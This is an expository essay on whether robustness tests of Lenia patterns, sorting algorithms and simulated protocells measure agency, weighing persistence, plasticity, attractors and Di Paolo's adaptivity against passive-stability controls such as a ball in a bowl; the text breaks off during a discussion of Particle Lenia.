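We can't tell from the program's code which changes belong to the environment, because, as Hamon and colleagues point out, the movement of the obstacles can itself be written as a rule of the cellular automaton. I count a change as environmental if, like moving obstacles and unlike a new kernel size, it doesn't alter how the pattern's cells affect one another. Noise is harder to classify because it enters through the update rule but can also be seen as constant bombardment from outside, like the heat that jostles molecules in a living cell. Maturana and Varela's cognitive domain consists of disturbances that a system undergoes, so obstacle tests sample it directly. Noise tests sample it only if noise counts as external, and the present scale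 tests don't sample it at all.

### The comparison with AI benchmarks

Hamon and colleagues compare their tests to reinforcement learning benchmarks, in which researchers train an agent in many generated environments and then test it in others. The parallel is fairly close. The goal-directed search adjusts the rule and the starting square much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network. The rule and starting square then stay fixed during the tests, but researchers often freeze a trained agent's weights before testing it too, so the lack of learning during a test is not a decisive difference. Hamon and colleagues also note that a Lenia run resembles a recurrent neural network, which repeatedly applies the same calculation to its own output.

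Training a robot changes its controller but not its world, whereas the Lenia search changes the rule that governs every cell on the grid, including the empty ones. A pattern may therefore score well because compact patterns are generally sturdy under that rule. To check, a tester could find other stable patterns under the same rule and run the same tests on them. If they all did equally well, the score would measure the rule more than any one pattern.

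A benchmark also gives every agent the same problems, which is difficult to arrange in Lenia. Plantec and colleagues point out that patterns with different rules can't exist in the same Lenia simulation. Each pattern is therefore tested in its own simulation, where the same noise setting or scale factor can produce a different disturbance. Reporting the noise that reaches a cell and the kernel radius after scaling would make the scores easier to compare.

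### Applying the tests to other systems

Much of the work on finding Lenia patterns measures stability without disturbing them. In *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, Faldor and Cully (2024) automatically bred large and varied populations of patterns. One of their quality measures used a neural network to compress each snapshot of a pattern into eight numbers, and gave higher scores to patterns whose numbers varied less over time. They intended this to capture basic features of life such as agency and stability. But a pattern that is steady when undisturbed can still be fragile, as Orbium is, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness. Faldor and Cully acknowledge that the measure also penalises patterns that change in a regular cycle.

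Plantec and colleagues optimised patterns in Flow-Lenia for four tasks: moving in one direction, turning, getting past obstacles and following a concentration gradient to its source. Because obstacles were part of the optimisation, success with them does not count as generalisation. Plantec and colleagues also warn that these patterns are difficult to compare with Lenia's, because Flow-Lenia conserves mass and so a pattern cannot simply vanish.

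Hamon and colleagues' tests would need changes to work on Flow-Lenia. Total mass in a closed simulation cannot fall to zero or double, so the mass limits in their survival rule would reject almost nothing. A pattern could lose all its structure and still pass if its matter stayed together, so a tester would have to compare its form with the original. The noise test would also need a substitute, because adding random amounts to cells would break the conservation of mass. One option is to raise Flow-Lenia's temperature, a setting that controls how widely matter spreads as it moves. This disturbs a pattern without creating or destroying matter, although it too changes the physics rather than the surroundings.

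## Ruling out passive stability

A pattern can pass all these tests without doing anything to survive, just as a ball in a bowl can. Suppose a tester pushes the ball sideways, giving it a speed drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 metres per second. Ignoring friction and spin, the ball stays inside a bowl of depth $h$ if its speed is below $\sqrt{2gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. That limit is 1.40 metres per second for a bowl 10 centimetres deep and 1.98 for one twice as deep, so the ball's robustness score is 0.70 in the shallow bowl and 0.99 in the deep one. It also generalises perfectly to balls of a different mass, since the limit doesn't depend on mass.

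Hamon and colleagues also require a sensorimotor agent to move. This rules out the ball in the bowl but not a ball rolling down a long, sloping gutter, which keeps moving and returns to the middle of the gutter after a sideways knock.

### Purpose defined by behaviour

Philosophers and engineers faced this difficulty long before Lenia, when they tried to define purpose by what a system does. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, only by its inputs and outputs. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

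Rosenblueth and colleagues separate active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for its response, from passive behaviour, in which the energy comes directly from outside. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way towards no final condition. They call purposeful behaviour teleological only if it is controlled by negative feedback, meaning that the object's distance from the goal continually corrects what it does.

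A ball in a bowl meets most of this definition. It ends in a definite place relative to the bowl, and the further it is from the bottom, the harder the slope pushes it back. Only the energy requirement clearly excludes it, since the ball's energy comes from the initial push and gravity.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950. According to Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful non purposeful behavior*, he rejected their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" for the relation between object and goal, and their claim that a system may reach a final condition. They had already conceded in the original paper that the definition of purposeful behaviour was too vague to be of much operational use.

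Later writers settled on two more precise marks of goal-directedness. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the ability to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. The philosopher Ernest Nagel recognised that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has both, and he tried to exclude it by adding conditions about a system's internal organisation.

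In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues that each of these conditions fails. A pendulum on a rubber band meets the requirement that at least two independent variables govern the system, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. A steel pendulum with a magnet under it meets the requirement of two independent restoring forces. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that together regulate the water in a mammal's blood, because each responds to the blood and not to the other. Nagel later proposed that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, must bring about the balance of forces. But a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on structure, since it stops returning if someone shatters the bowl.

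Bedau concludes that making a pendulum more complex will never make it goal-directed. He thinks goal-directedness also requires value. If an animal had a marble in a bowl-shaped organ and used it to keep its balance, the marble's behaviour would serve a goal because it would benefit the animal. His view would explain why the search for a purely behavioural criterion for goal-directedness kept failing, but applying it requires a way to establish that something can be good or bad for the system, which no robustness score provides.

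### Putting numbers on persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put aside the search for a definition and measured the two marks in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They count the moves that bring the system closer to its goal, $G$, out of all its moves, $N$, and correct for the share $R$ that would do so by chance:

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

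Persistence $P$ is 1 if every move is towards the goal and 0 if the system does no better than chance. A bacterium that makes 52 out of 100 moves towards food, when chance would give 50, has a persistence of 0.04.

To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line with slope $S$, and define plasticity as $Q = 1/S$. A system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1, and one whose path grows by two metres for every extra metre of starting distance scores one half.

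Lee and McShea applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with a chemical gradient and to a person searching a metal plate with one fingertip for a hidden heat source.

| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | About 0.04 along most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the goal line was |
| Person, 40 searches | 0.39 to 0.48 close to the heat source | 0.18 |
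| Ball released from rest in a round bowl | 1 | 1 |

The last row is not from Lee and McShea, but it follows from their formulas. In their scheme a trial ends when the system first reaches the goal, and a ball released from rest heads directly for the bottom, so it scores higher than both the bacterium and the person. Lee and McShea warn that their scores cannot identify a goal-directed system, and that their bacterium and person are not comparable because the set-ups differed so much. Their measures can show that one bacterium is more persistent than another, but only once someone has established on other grounds that bacteria pursue goals.

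The measures would also work for a damaged Lenia pattern if the "goal" is its usual form and the distance is the measure of resemblance that Cool and colleagues use. Testers should estimate the chance rate $R$ by making random changes to the pattern's cells and counting how many of them help. On a line, half of all random moves lead towards the goal, but a random change to a damaged pattern will nearly always make it worse, so assuming $R = 0.5$ would underestimate the pattern's persistence.

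### Goals as attractors, and the dispute over energy

Recovery is common because, as *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (2023) explains, systems that lose energy generally converge to attractors. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as an attractor and argues that persistence, plasticity and negative feedback follow from this. As long as a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin of attraction, the dynamics compensate for it. This requires neither a conscious intention nor a future state that causes a present one.

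Heylighen excludes the ball by restricting goals to attractors far from equilibrium. A system is far from equilibrium if it keeps going only while energy or matter flows through it, as a living cell does. A ball at rest needs no such flow. In a passage that Cool and colleagues quote, he says the ball's return does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness".

Cool and colleagues object that this also excludes Lenia, whose patterns meet many of the classic criteria but have no obvious energy variable. They worry about excluding any system whose use of energy is unusual or hidden, however rich its behaviour. Early cyberneticists held a similar view. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* describes energy as "immaterial" to the study of feedback, because the circuit carried information.

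The objection shows that the restriction as it stands cannot be applied to Lenia, but the distinction behind it may still be right. A cell needs a continuing process to hold it together while it recovers, and the ball does not. A useful substitute for energy would have to preserve this difference.

One candidate is entropy, a measure of how many states a system might be in. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) points out that goal-directed behaviour leads from many starting states to one end state, so the system's entropy must fall. Lenia meets this condition without any energy, because many damaged forms turn into the same pattern. But a ball with friction also meets it, because the ball ends at the bottom of the bowl wherever it starts.

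Another possible criterion is the shape of the attractor. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) distinguishes systems at equilibrium, which settle around a fixed point, from systems far from equilibrium, which keep moving through different states. The result for Lenia depends on how one describes the pattern, because a glider never settles on the grid, but its form hardly changes to an observer travelling with it. A steady candle flame is also hard to classify by this criterion, because it keeps nearly the same shape and temperature while it burns through its wax.

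A more direct substitute is to cut off whatever keeps the system going. In Lenia, a tester can let the pattern form and then change the growth function so that it never exceeds 0, which lets cells decay but not grow. A moving pattern would keep losing matter at the back without replacing it at the front, so it would shrink and probably vanish. A pattern that never changes would stay the same, because each of its non-zero cells either already has zero growth or is at the maximum value of 1, where further growth makes no difference. This test distinguishes moving patterns from the ball without using the concept of energy, but it doesn't distinguish them from a flame.

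### Four systems for comparison

Robustness tests need negative controls. In a laboratory, a negative control is a sample that should give no reaction, so a reaction means something is wrong with the test. Before testing a candidate, the tester should run equivalent tests on systems that are supposed to have no agency and see whether those systems fail.

| Control system | Disturbance | Survival criterion | Result if its supply is cut off |
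|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Pushes at random speeds | Comes to rest at the bottom | No supply to cut off |
| Thermostat and heater | Open windows, cold nights | Room returns to the set temperature | Regulation stops, but the device stays intact |
| Unchanging Lenia pattern | The disks and noise used for the candidate | The rule used for the candidate | Pattern stays as it was |
| Candle flame | Gusts of wind | Still burning after a minute | Flame goes out |

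A ball in a deep bowl will score highly unless the tester pushes it very hard. A high score on the original tests therefore cannot distinguish agency from passive stability, because a wide basin of attraction is enough to produce one.

A high score for the thermostat would show that the tests detect feedback. Unlike the ball, a thermostat measures temperature and switches on a power source in response. But it regulates the room and does nothing to maintain itself, and someone else chose the target temperature. Not everyone would accept it as a negative control. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, groups thermostats with torpedoes and food-seeking organisms, and CLEA's research project description, *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, also includes them among systems with goals. Testers should state in advance what score they expect for a thermostat, because they may be tempted to call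 it a primitive agent if it scores well.

The unchanging Lenia pattern is the most informative control because it can be tested with the same disks and survival rule as a moving pattern. Scores for a ball and a Lenia pattern are hard to compare because metres per second can't be converted into a number of moving disks. The tester should place the disks so that they overlap the control, which would otherwise survive by never meeting one. If the control then does as well as a moving pattern under the same growth rule, neither movement nor turnover is necessary for a high score.

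A flame is harder to exclude than a ball. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it recovers its shape after a light gust. A grass fire also spreads around ponds. If flames score highly, then processes can pass the tests by sustaining themselves, even if they do nothing to detect or avoid their own end.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas give a reason to exclude flames in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. They argue that a self-organising process on its own tends to undermine itself, as a flame does by using up its fuel, and that teleology begins when two such processes are linked so that each limits the other's tendency to run down. Standard Lenia can't test for this because its patterns grow without consuming anything. A tester would have to add a resource that patterns consume, then see whether any pattern slows its own consumption before the resource runs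 out.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Sorting numbers is a borderline case in which every rule is known. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) took three standard sorting methods and removed the central program that normally carries them out. Each number became a "cell" that followed its own copy of the rule. In their version of bubble sort, for example, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.

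They then froze some of the cells. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable frozen cell stays where it is. The cells have no rule for dealing with a frozen neighbour, or even for checking whether a swap worked. Each list had 100 cells, and Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times.

The self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than lists sorted by the usual central programs. Which method left the fewest errors depended on whether the frozen cells could be moved. With three movable frozen cells, bubble sort left an average of 2.6 cells out of order and selection sort left 13.2. With three immovable ones, bubble sort left 5.4 and selection sort left 2.9.

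The more disputed result concerns what Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification, a temporary move away from the goal that allows progress later. They measured how sorted a list is by the share of cells that are larger than the cell to their left, counting the first cell as correct. They scored each episode as the later gain minus the earlier loss, divided by that loss. In bubble sort, the average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. In insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

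Zhang and colleagues conclude that two of the methods backtrack more when they meet obstacles, which random wandering would not explain. They describe the results as the beginnings of "minimal agency" and find them remarkable because the rules are deterministic and include no feedback about progress.

Their own figures also support a more sceptical reading. With no frozen cells, bubble sort already backtracks nearly two-thirds as much as it does with three, and insertion sort over nine-tenths as much. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 suggests why. Three of its four cells count as correct. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and leaves only two cells correct. Two more swaps complete the sorting. The share of correct cells fell by 25 percentage points and then rose by 50, which gives a delayed gratification of 1 by Zhang and colleagues' formula.

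But the first swap was progress by another standard measure, the number of pairs in the wrong order, which fell from three to two. Every swap in bubble sort or insertion sort exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it reduces this number by exactly one, with or without frozen cells. By this measure the list never backtracks, just as a marble in a winding channel keeps rolling downhill even where a bend increases its straight-line distance from the end.

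A defender could reply that some such measure exists for any successful detour. When a dog runs round a fence to reach food, the remaining length of its route falls at every step. However, the dog has to turn away from food it can see or smell, whereas a cell follows its rule about its neighbours, and each application of the rule removes an error. The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 still needs an explanation, but it is weak evidence that the list is working round an obstacle.

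Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different sorting methods and found that cells of the same kind gathered, although no cell could detect another's method. The share of cells next to one of their own kind peaked at 0.72 when bubble and selection sort were mixed, against 0.65 in a control where cells were labelled as two kinds but all followed the same method. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as bubble sort, so its cells may reach their places first. The researchers tested this by allowing repeated values, so clusters could last without disturbing the order. Clusters lasted to the end in the two pairings that included selection sort, and the researchers accept that the difference in speed can explain this.

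The remaining results are good evidence of robustness. A list without a central program tolerates broken parts better than a list with one, and it reaches the same order from any starting arrangement if nothing is broken. The list therefore has persistence and plasticity, but the ball also has both.

### Whether everything can have a little agency

Some researchers accept this comparison and conclude that sorted lists, and even balls, have a very small degree of goal-directedness. Cool and colleagues suggest a single spectrum that includes the ball in a bowl, Lenia patterns and living things. On this view the ball belongs at the bottom of the spectrum, so it is not a counterexample.

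A scale of goal-directedness can be useful even if nearly every process has a place on it, as long as it puts them in an informative order. Everything has a temperature, for example, but thermometers are still useful because they give different readings for ice and steam. Nagel was therefore too quick to conclude, in a passage that Bedau quotes, that if nearly every process is goal-directed, the term no longer distinguishes anything and is "superfluous".

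The robustness score fails in this way, because the ball in the deep bowl scores 0.99, while the best group of Lenia patterns scored 0.32 against the fastest disks. Gradualists need the ball to have only a little agency, but its score is nearly the maximum. Harder pushes would lower the score, but the tester would then be choosing the disturbances to get the expected answer. Agency may still come in degrees, as gradualists hold, but that doesn't justify using robustness to measure them.

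Cool and colleagues propose ranking systems by the structure of their attractors instead of by their energy use. Their main example is agnosiophobia, their name for the tendency of three of their four Lenia patterns to turn away from hidden regions of the grid. The patterns reacted as soon as a region came within range of their kernels, before they reached it. To find out why, the researchers hid a three-by-three patch of cells at each point of a pattern's body in turn. Patches on the right side made the pattern turn left, and vice versa. The points that caused the sharpest turns lay next to points where a patch was fatal, and the pattern made large turns only when it became badly distorted and recovered slowly.

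Cool and colleagues attribute this to two properties. The pattern can change its heading without changing its form, and disturbances push it towards new headings, which in these cases tend to lead away from danger. This explanation is more informative than a survival score because it describes how a system recovers as well as whether it does.

Even so, a ball in a circular trough has both properties. If a bat hits it along the trough, it rolls away from the bat and comes to rest somewhere else at the same height. Cool and colleagues can reply that the ball has a much simpler set of responses, so it belongs lower on the spectrum. But they don't yet have a formula that would put it there, and they leave open whether the geometry of basins is enough to measure goal-directedness.

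Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give an enactivist account in which goals are also attractors, but temporary ones that serve the organism's wider self-maintenance. A hungry animal stops seeking food once it has eaten, and then does something else. The ball has the same attractor for as long as the bowl lasts. As far as the tests show, a Lenia pattern also keeps the same attractor for as long as it lasts.

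A thermostat detects and corrects deviations, but its own survival doesn't depend on the corrections. A flame keeps itself going but can't detect that its fuel is running out. Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity, as distinct from robustness, requires a system to both maintain itself and detect and correct deviations. To outperform these controls, a candidate would therefore have to respond to threats to its own survival before they destroy it.

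## Testing whether the system regulates its own condition

Di Paolo proposed the concept of adaptivity in a 2005 article, *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, to fill a gap he saw in Maturana and Varela's theory. In that theory, a system is either autopoietic or not, and one that remains autopoietic after a disturbance is robust to it. Remaining autopoietic doesn't show that the system did anything to avoid falling apart, or that it was worse off when it came close. Di Paolo concludes that autopoiesis implies only robustness and that agency also requires adaptivity.

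Di Paolo illustrates the gap with an animal falling off a cliff. The animal is still autopoietic as it falls, because its cells keep working until it lands. By the standard of autopoiesis alone, it is doing no worse in mid-air than it was on the path. An animal that notices the edge and steps back does more, because it treats walking towards the edge differently from walking away.

Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, quote Di Paolo's definition in full. Adaptivity is a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to the environment. When its state is "sufficiently close" to the boundary of viability, two things have to happen:

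1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly.
2. As a result, tendencies towards the boundary weaken or reverse, so the system does not reach the boundary while still moving outwards.

Part 1 describes how the system works, and part 2 describes what it achieves. A survival score is evidence only about part 2, and that evidence is weak because a system can survive just by starting far from the boundary.

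### Three systems with the same score

A hypothetical example shows which tests would do better. A single number describes the condition of each of three systems. Each number starts at 5, and a system ceases to exist if its number goes below 0 or above 10.

- The inert system stays wherever a push leaves it.
- The returning system has a constant restoring force. It moves 1 unit back towards 5 at every step until it gets there.
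- The edge-sensitive system does nothing between 3 and 7. At 3 or below, or at 7 or above, it moves 2 units towards the middle at each step.

| Test | Inert | Returning | Edge-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push of random size, from −6 to +6 | 83% survive | 83% survive | 83% survive |
| Ten pushes of 3 in random directions, three steps apart | 3% survive | All survive | All survive |
| Pushes of +3, two steps apart | Dies at the second push | Dies at the fourth push | Survives |
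| One push of +1 | Stays at 6 | Returns to 5 | Stays at 6 |
| One push of +3 | Stays at 8 | Returns to 5 in three steps | Moves to 6 in one step and stops |

The single random push gives all three systems the same robustness score, because any push of more than 5 units is immediately fatal, and a system survives any smaller push whether or not it responds. Repeated pushes distinguish the inert system from the other two, because it is still near the limit when the next push comes.

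More frequent pushes also separate the returning system from the edge-sensitive one, but only because the edge-sensitive one moves twice as fast. A returning system that moved 2 units per step would survive too. Repeated pushes therefore measure the strength of a response, not its type. To find where in its range a system starts to respond, a tester has to use pushes too small to kill it and watch what it does next.

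### Whether a restoring force is enough

It is debatable whether the returning system already meets Di Paolo's definition. It clearly satisfies part 2 as long as the pushes are not too large or too frequent, since it turns every drift towards a limit into a movement away from it. Part 1 is harder to judge, because the system's response depends on which limit is nearer but not on how near that limit is. The system moves down when it is above 5 and up when it is below, but it moves at the same speed at 6 as at 9.

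The edge-sensitive system, which responds only when it is close to a limit, doesn't distinguish tendencies either. Suppose a current carries it upwards from 8 by half a unit per step in one run, and downwards from 8 by the same amount in another. It makes the same first move in both runs because it responds only to its position. To distinguish them, it would have to respond to the trend, for example by comparing its position with the one a step earlier. Neither system is adaptive on a strict reading of part 1. A reading that considers only results would count both as adaptive, but it would also count a ball in a bowl.

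Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, point out that Di Paolo does not say how close is "sufficiently close", or how to define the "tendencies" and "velocity" of a system's state. A tester has to settle these points before measuring anything.

Barandiaran and Moreno would exclude the returning system because of how it works. They describe three ways to be robust. A candle flame or a hurricane has only a buffer, a margin within which it can vary without going out or breaking up. A simple self-producing cell may have structural stability, in which the processes that build the cell also compensate for disturbances. Adaptive regulation requires a subsystem, partly separate from those processes, that detects conditions and switches or adjusts the processes in response. They require this because they argue that whatever detects and corrects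 a problem must be distinct from the thing it corrects. By this standard the returning system is structurally stable but not adaptive.

They give examples from bacteria:

| Bacterium | What it does | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives inside insects | Takes what it needs from very steady surroundings, with hardly any regulation left | Alive, but neither adaptive nor an agent |
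| *E. coli* when glucose runs low | Detects lactose and switches on the genes for digesting it | Adaptive, but not agency, because the changes are mainly internal |
| *E. coli* in a sugar gradient | Compares sugar levels over time and swims towards higher ones | Adaptive agency |

*Buchnera* makes it hard to infer agency from survival. These bacteria have persisted inside insects, yet Barandiaran and Moreno think they have almost no adaptivity. But requiring a separate subsystem for adaptivity may be too strict. If a cell's ordinary chemistry reliably kept it away from danger, it would seem arbitrary to deny that the cell was adaptive just because no identifiable part was responsible.

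### Patterns that turn away from hidden regions

The experiment on Lenia that comes closest to testing adaptivity is Cool and colleagues' study of hidden regions. They placed each of four moving patterns at the centre of ten environments, facing in each of 360 directions, which makes 3,600 runs per pattern. The environments contained hidden regions of various sizes and shapes, which the rule leaves out of each cell's neighbourhood average. If $B$ is 1 in hidden cells and 0 elsewhere, that average becomes

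$$U = \frac{K * (A(1-B))}{K * (1-B)}.$$

Suppose a quarter of the kernel's weight falls on an empty region and the remaining cells contribute 0.12. If the region is visible, the average is 0.12, and Orbium's growth function gives −0.88. If the region is hidden, the average is 0.12/0.75 = 0.16 and growth is +0.58, so cells that would have faded grow instead. Hiding a region therefore physically disturbs a nearby pattern, even if the region is empty.

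Three of the patterns turned away from hidden regions in different ways, and the fourth, S1s, usually died when it met one. The table compares these responses with the effects of hiding small patches on each pattern's body.

| Pattern | Near hidden regions | Sites where a small patch is fatal | Turns caused by small patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2u (Orbium) | Turns away before contact; survives longest on average | Centre of the leading edge, extending into the core | Up to nearly 180° |
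| K4s | Follows an edge, or reverses after a head-on encounter | A few, behind the sites that cause turning | Either slight or close to a full reversal |
| K6s | Often travels along edges | None | Weak |
| S1s | Usually dies | Most of the front | Weak |

Toughness and responsiveness did not go together. No patch killed K6s, and it survived long exposure to hidden regions, but it turned only weakly, whereas Orbium has a vulnerable core and turns sharply. A survival score would not have shown this contrast, since both patterns did well in most environments. K6s may be less tough than its lack of fatal sites suggests, because some patches along its midline made it explode or change form, which doesn't count as death.

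Cool and colleagues call the mechanism "partial equifinality", because a disturbed pattern returns to the same form but not necessarily to the same heading. They think large turns happen close to the edge of the basin of attraction, and that the body's layout also matters. On Orbium, the sites that cause turning lie ahead of the fatal ones, so it starts to turn before a hidden region affects its core. S1s has fatal sites at its very front, with no such buffer ahead of them. No small patch pushed K6s close enough to death to turn it sharply.

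This account fits the four patterns, but four is a small number, and the link between fragility and turning differs among them. S1s is the most fragile and turns weakly. Cool and colleagues also used only one kind of disturbance at one scale, and they cannot yet predict from a rule whether its patterns will turn away. They accept that their explanation covers why patterns turn near the edge of the basin, but not why they turn away from the danger rather than towards it.

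The turning happens near the limit of viability and usually leads away from the threat, which meets much of Di Paolo's requirement. It is less clear that this pattern distinguishes self-regulation from a passive change of course. The hidden region deforms one side of the body, and the deformed body travels in a new direction. A boat can also turn away from rocks before it is wrecked because a wave bouncing off them hits its bow, but that doesn't mean the boat detected the rocks.

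Cool and colleagues also didn't measure how much the turning contributes to survival. Orbium turns and lives longest, but K6s also does well with little turning. Comparing patterns with different rules can't isolate the effect of turning, because the patterns differ in many other ways. A better comparison would use the same pattern with and without its turns.

### Cells that respond to their own metabolism

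Simulated cells make this comparison easier, because a modeller can add behaviour to a cell or take it away. Barandiaran and Egbert start with a cell that does not move. Let $A$ be the concentration of the chemicals that make up its metabolism and $F$ the concentration of food. The metabolism turns food into more of itself, and it also decays:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\frac{0.45}{6}A^3 + \frac{F}{2}A^2 - A$$

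The first term is the production reaction running backwards, which limits growth when $A$ is high. The middle term is production, and the last is decay. If $F$ stays at 1.4, a cell that starts with $A$ above 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 declines to 0, which is death. If $F$ stays below about 1.09, every cell dies, whatever its starting $A$.

The viability limit in this model therefore comes from the cell's chemistry and food supply, so nobody had to choose a threshold. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the states of a living cell into three regions. In the viable region, the cell will live if nothing changes. In the precarious region, it will die unless its food supply improves. In the terminal region, it is still alive, but no possible improvement can come fast enough to save it. With these regions, autopoiesis is no longer all-or-nothing, since a cell can become precarious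 and recover.

For every precarious state, there is a smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell. Barandiaran and Egbert call the set of these increases the normative field. A cell follows the norm if the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with the field. It can follow the norm and still die if it moves towards food too slowly. A tester can therefore measure whether a response goes in the direction that the system's condition requires, as well as whether the system survives.

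They then let the cell swim up a food gradient in which $F$ reaches 2 at the peak. A cell with $A$ at 3, in a place where $F$ is 1.0, dies if it stays there. If it swims at the speed the model assumes, $A$ first falls to about 2.7 and then recovers as food becomes more plentiful. A cell at the same place with $A$ at 1 dies either way, because even at the peak a cell needs an $A$ of about 1.09 to sustain itself. The states in which a cell survives only if it swims form what Barandiaran and Egbert call the adaptive region. Its size depends on the environment as well as the cell, so a measurement in one gradient does not carry over to another.

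The main weakness of the model, as a test of Di Paolo's definition, is that the cell responds to food and not to its own condition. It would swim up the food gradient the same way whether its metabolism was thriving or failing. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that a system like this can follow norms while being "blind" to them, and doubt whether that is enough for agency in the full sense.

Other models connect behaviour to the system's own state. *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms* (Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "viability-based behaviour" for the way simple entities regulate their environment in response to their own health, and suggests that the precursors of life may already have done this. *Chemo-ethology of an Adaptive Protocell* describes an early simulation of a molecular protocell (a simple model of a cell). Its subtitle, "Sensorless Sensitivity to Implicit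 Viability Conditions", refers to the idea that a cell can respond to its needs without a dedicated sensor.

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) presents one of the clearest examples of a system that regulates its own condition. It simulates chemotaxis (movement in response to chemicals) in bacteria that alternate between running in a straight line and tumbling, which changes their direction at random. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of a substance that the metabolism produces, and the bacteria have no sensor for food. A well-fed bacterium tumbles constantly and stays where it is. When its metabolism slows down, it tumbles less and wanders off.

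One of their six experiments shows how to test whether a system responds to its own condition. They placed 100 bacteria in a square with one food source in the upper right corner and a different one in the lower right, and the bacteria gathered at both. Halfway through the run, the researchers added a chemical that stopped the bacteria from using one of the foods. The bacteria left that food and continued to gather at the other. Bacteria that merely detected the food would have stayed, because its concentration had not changed.

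The same method works on real bacteria. Egbert and colleagues recount that when *Azospirillum brasilense* is prevented from metabolising an attractant, it loses its attraction to that chemical but not to others. By contrast, Julius Adler found in the 1960s that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise. This was strong evidence that *E. coli* responds to its surroundings independently of its metabolism, although later experiments showed that metabolism influences its movement too.

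Two other experiments support the interpretation that the simulated bacteria respond to their overall metabolic state. When a second food was plentiful everywhere, they stopped gathering at the original source. When the researchers added a metabolic poison to an area with uniform food, the bacteria moved away from it, although nothing in the model detects poison as such.

These bacteria come closer to Di Paolo's definition than the swimming cell does, but they don't fully meet it. Their tumbling depends on the current level of a metabolic product, not on whether that level is rising or falling, so they resemble the invented systems that respond only to position. The experiments also record where the bacteria go but not how many survive, so they show that the bacteria are sensitive to their metabolism but not how much this sensitivity protects them from death. The 2010 model is also in tension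 with Barandiaran's earlier work with Moreno, because it deliberately leaves out the separate signalling pathway that they had thought adaptivity required.

Responding to its own condition does not guarantee that a system will survive longer. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) compares simple models and finds that behaviour driven only by metabolism and behaviour driven only by the environment fail to prolong survival in different situations. A simple switch between the two was enough to combine them effectively. A system that ignores its own condition can therefore outlive one that monitors it if the test conditions favour external sensing.

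### Adaptivity as longer life or greater variety

Agmon and colleagues defined adaptivity differently in *Ontogeny and adaptivity in a model protocell* (2015). They subjected a simulated protocell to a series of disturbances and mapped the forms it changed into. They defined a form's viability as the expected lifespan of a protocell that starts in that form. Local adaptivity measures how viability changes when the protocell goes from one form to another, and global adaptivity measures whether viability tends to increase over a longer series of changes.

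If a disturbance turns a form that would last 100 steps on average into one that would last 300, the change is adaptive in this sense. Unlike a simple survival score, the measure accounts for how close the protocell is to death. However, the improvement may be luck. Someone who falls down a hole into a bomb shelter can expect to live longer, but did nothing to bring that about. A rise in expected lifespan is not enough to show that the system responded to its own tendency towards the limit, as Di Paolo's definition requires.

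A tester who uses lifespan also has to follow individual protocells. Suppose half of a group have a form with a 50% chance of dying in each disturbance, the other half have a form with a 10% chance, and no protocell changes form. After three disturbances, about 85% of the survivors have the sturdier form. The group's average expected lifespan has risen even though no individual has become safer.

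Agmon and colleagues found that a simple adaptive change in their protocell depended on processes spread through the cell's space, not on an explicit regulatory mechanism. Barandiaran and Moreno would therefore class the change as structural stability. On a less demanding reading of Di Paolo, it could count as regulation, provided that these processes responded differently as the protocell approached its limit.

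In *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) moved much further from the original definition. Particle Lenia replaces the grid with particles that attract and repel one another, each moving in the direction that lowers its own energy. The researchers let 200 particles settle for 4,000 steps, suddenly doubled their spread along one axis, and followed them until step 10,000. They repeated this 100 times for each setting of the growth function.

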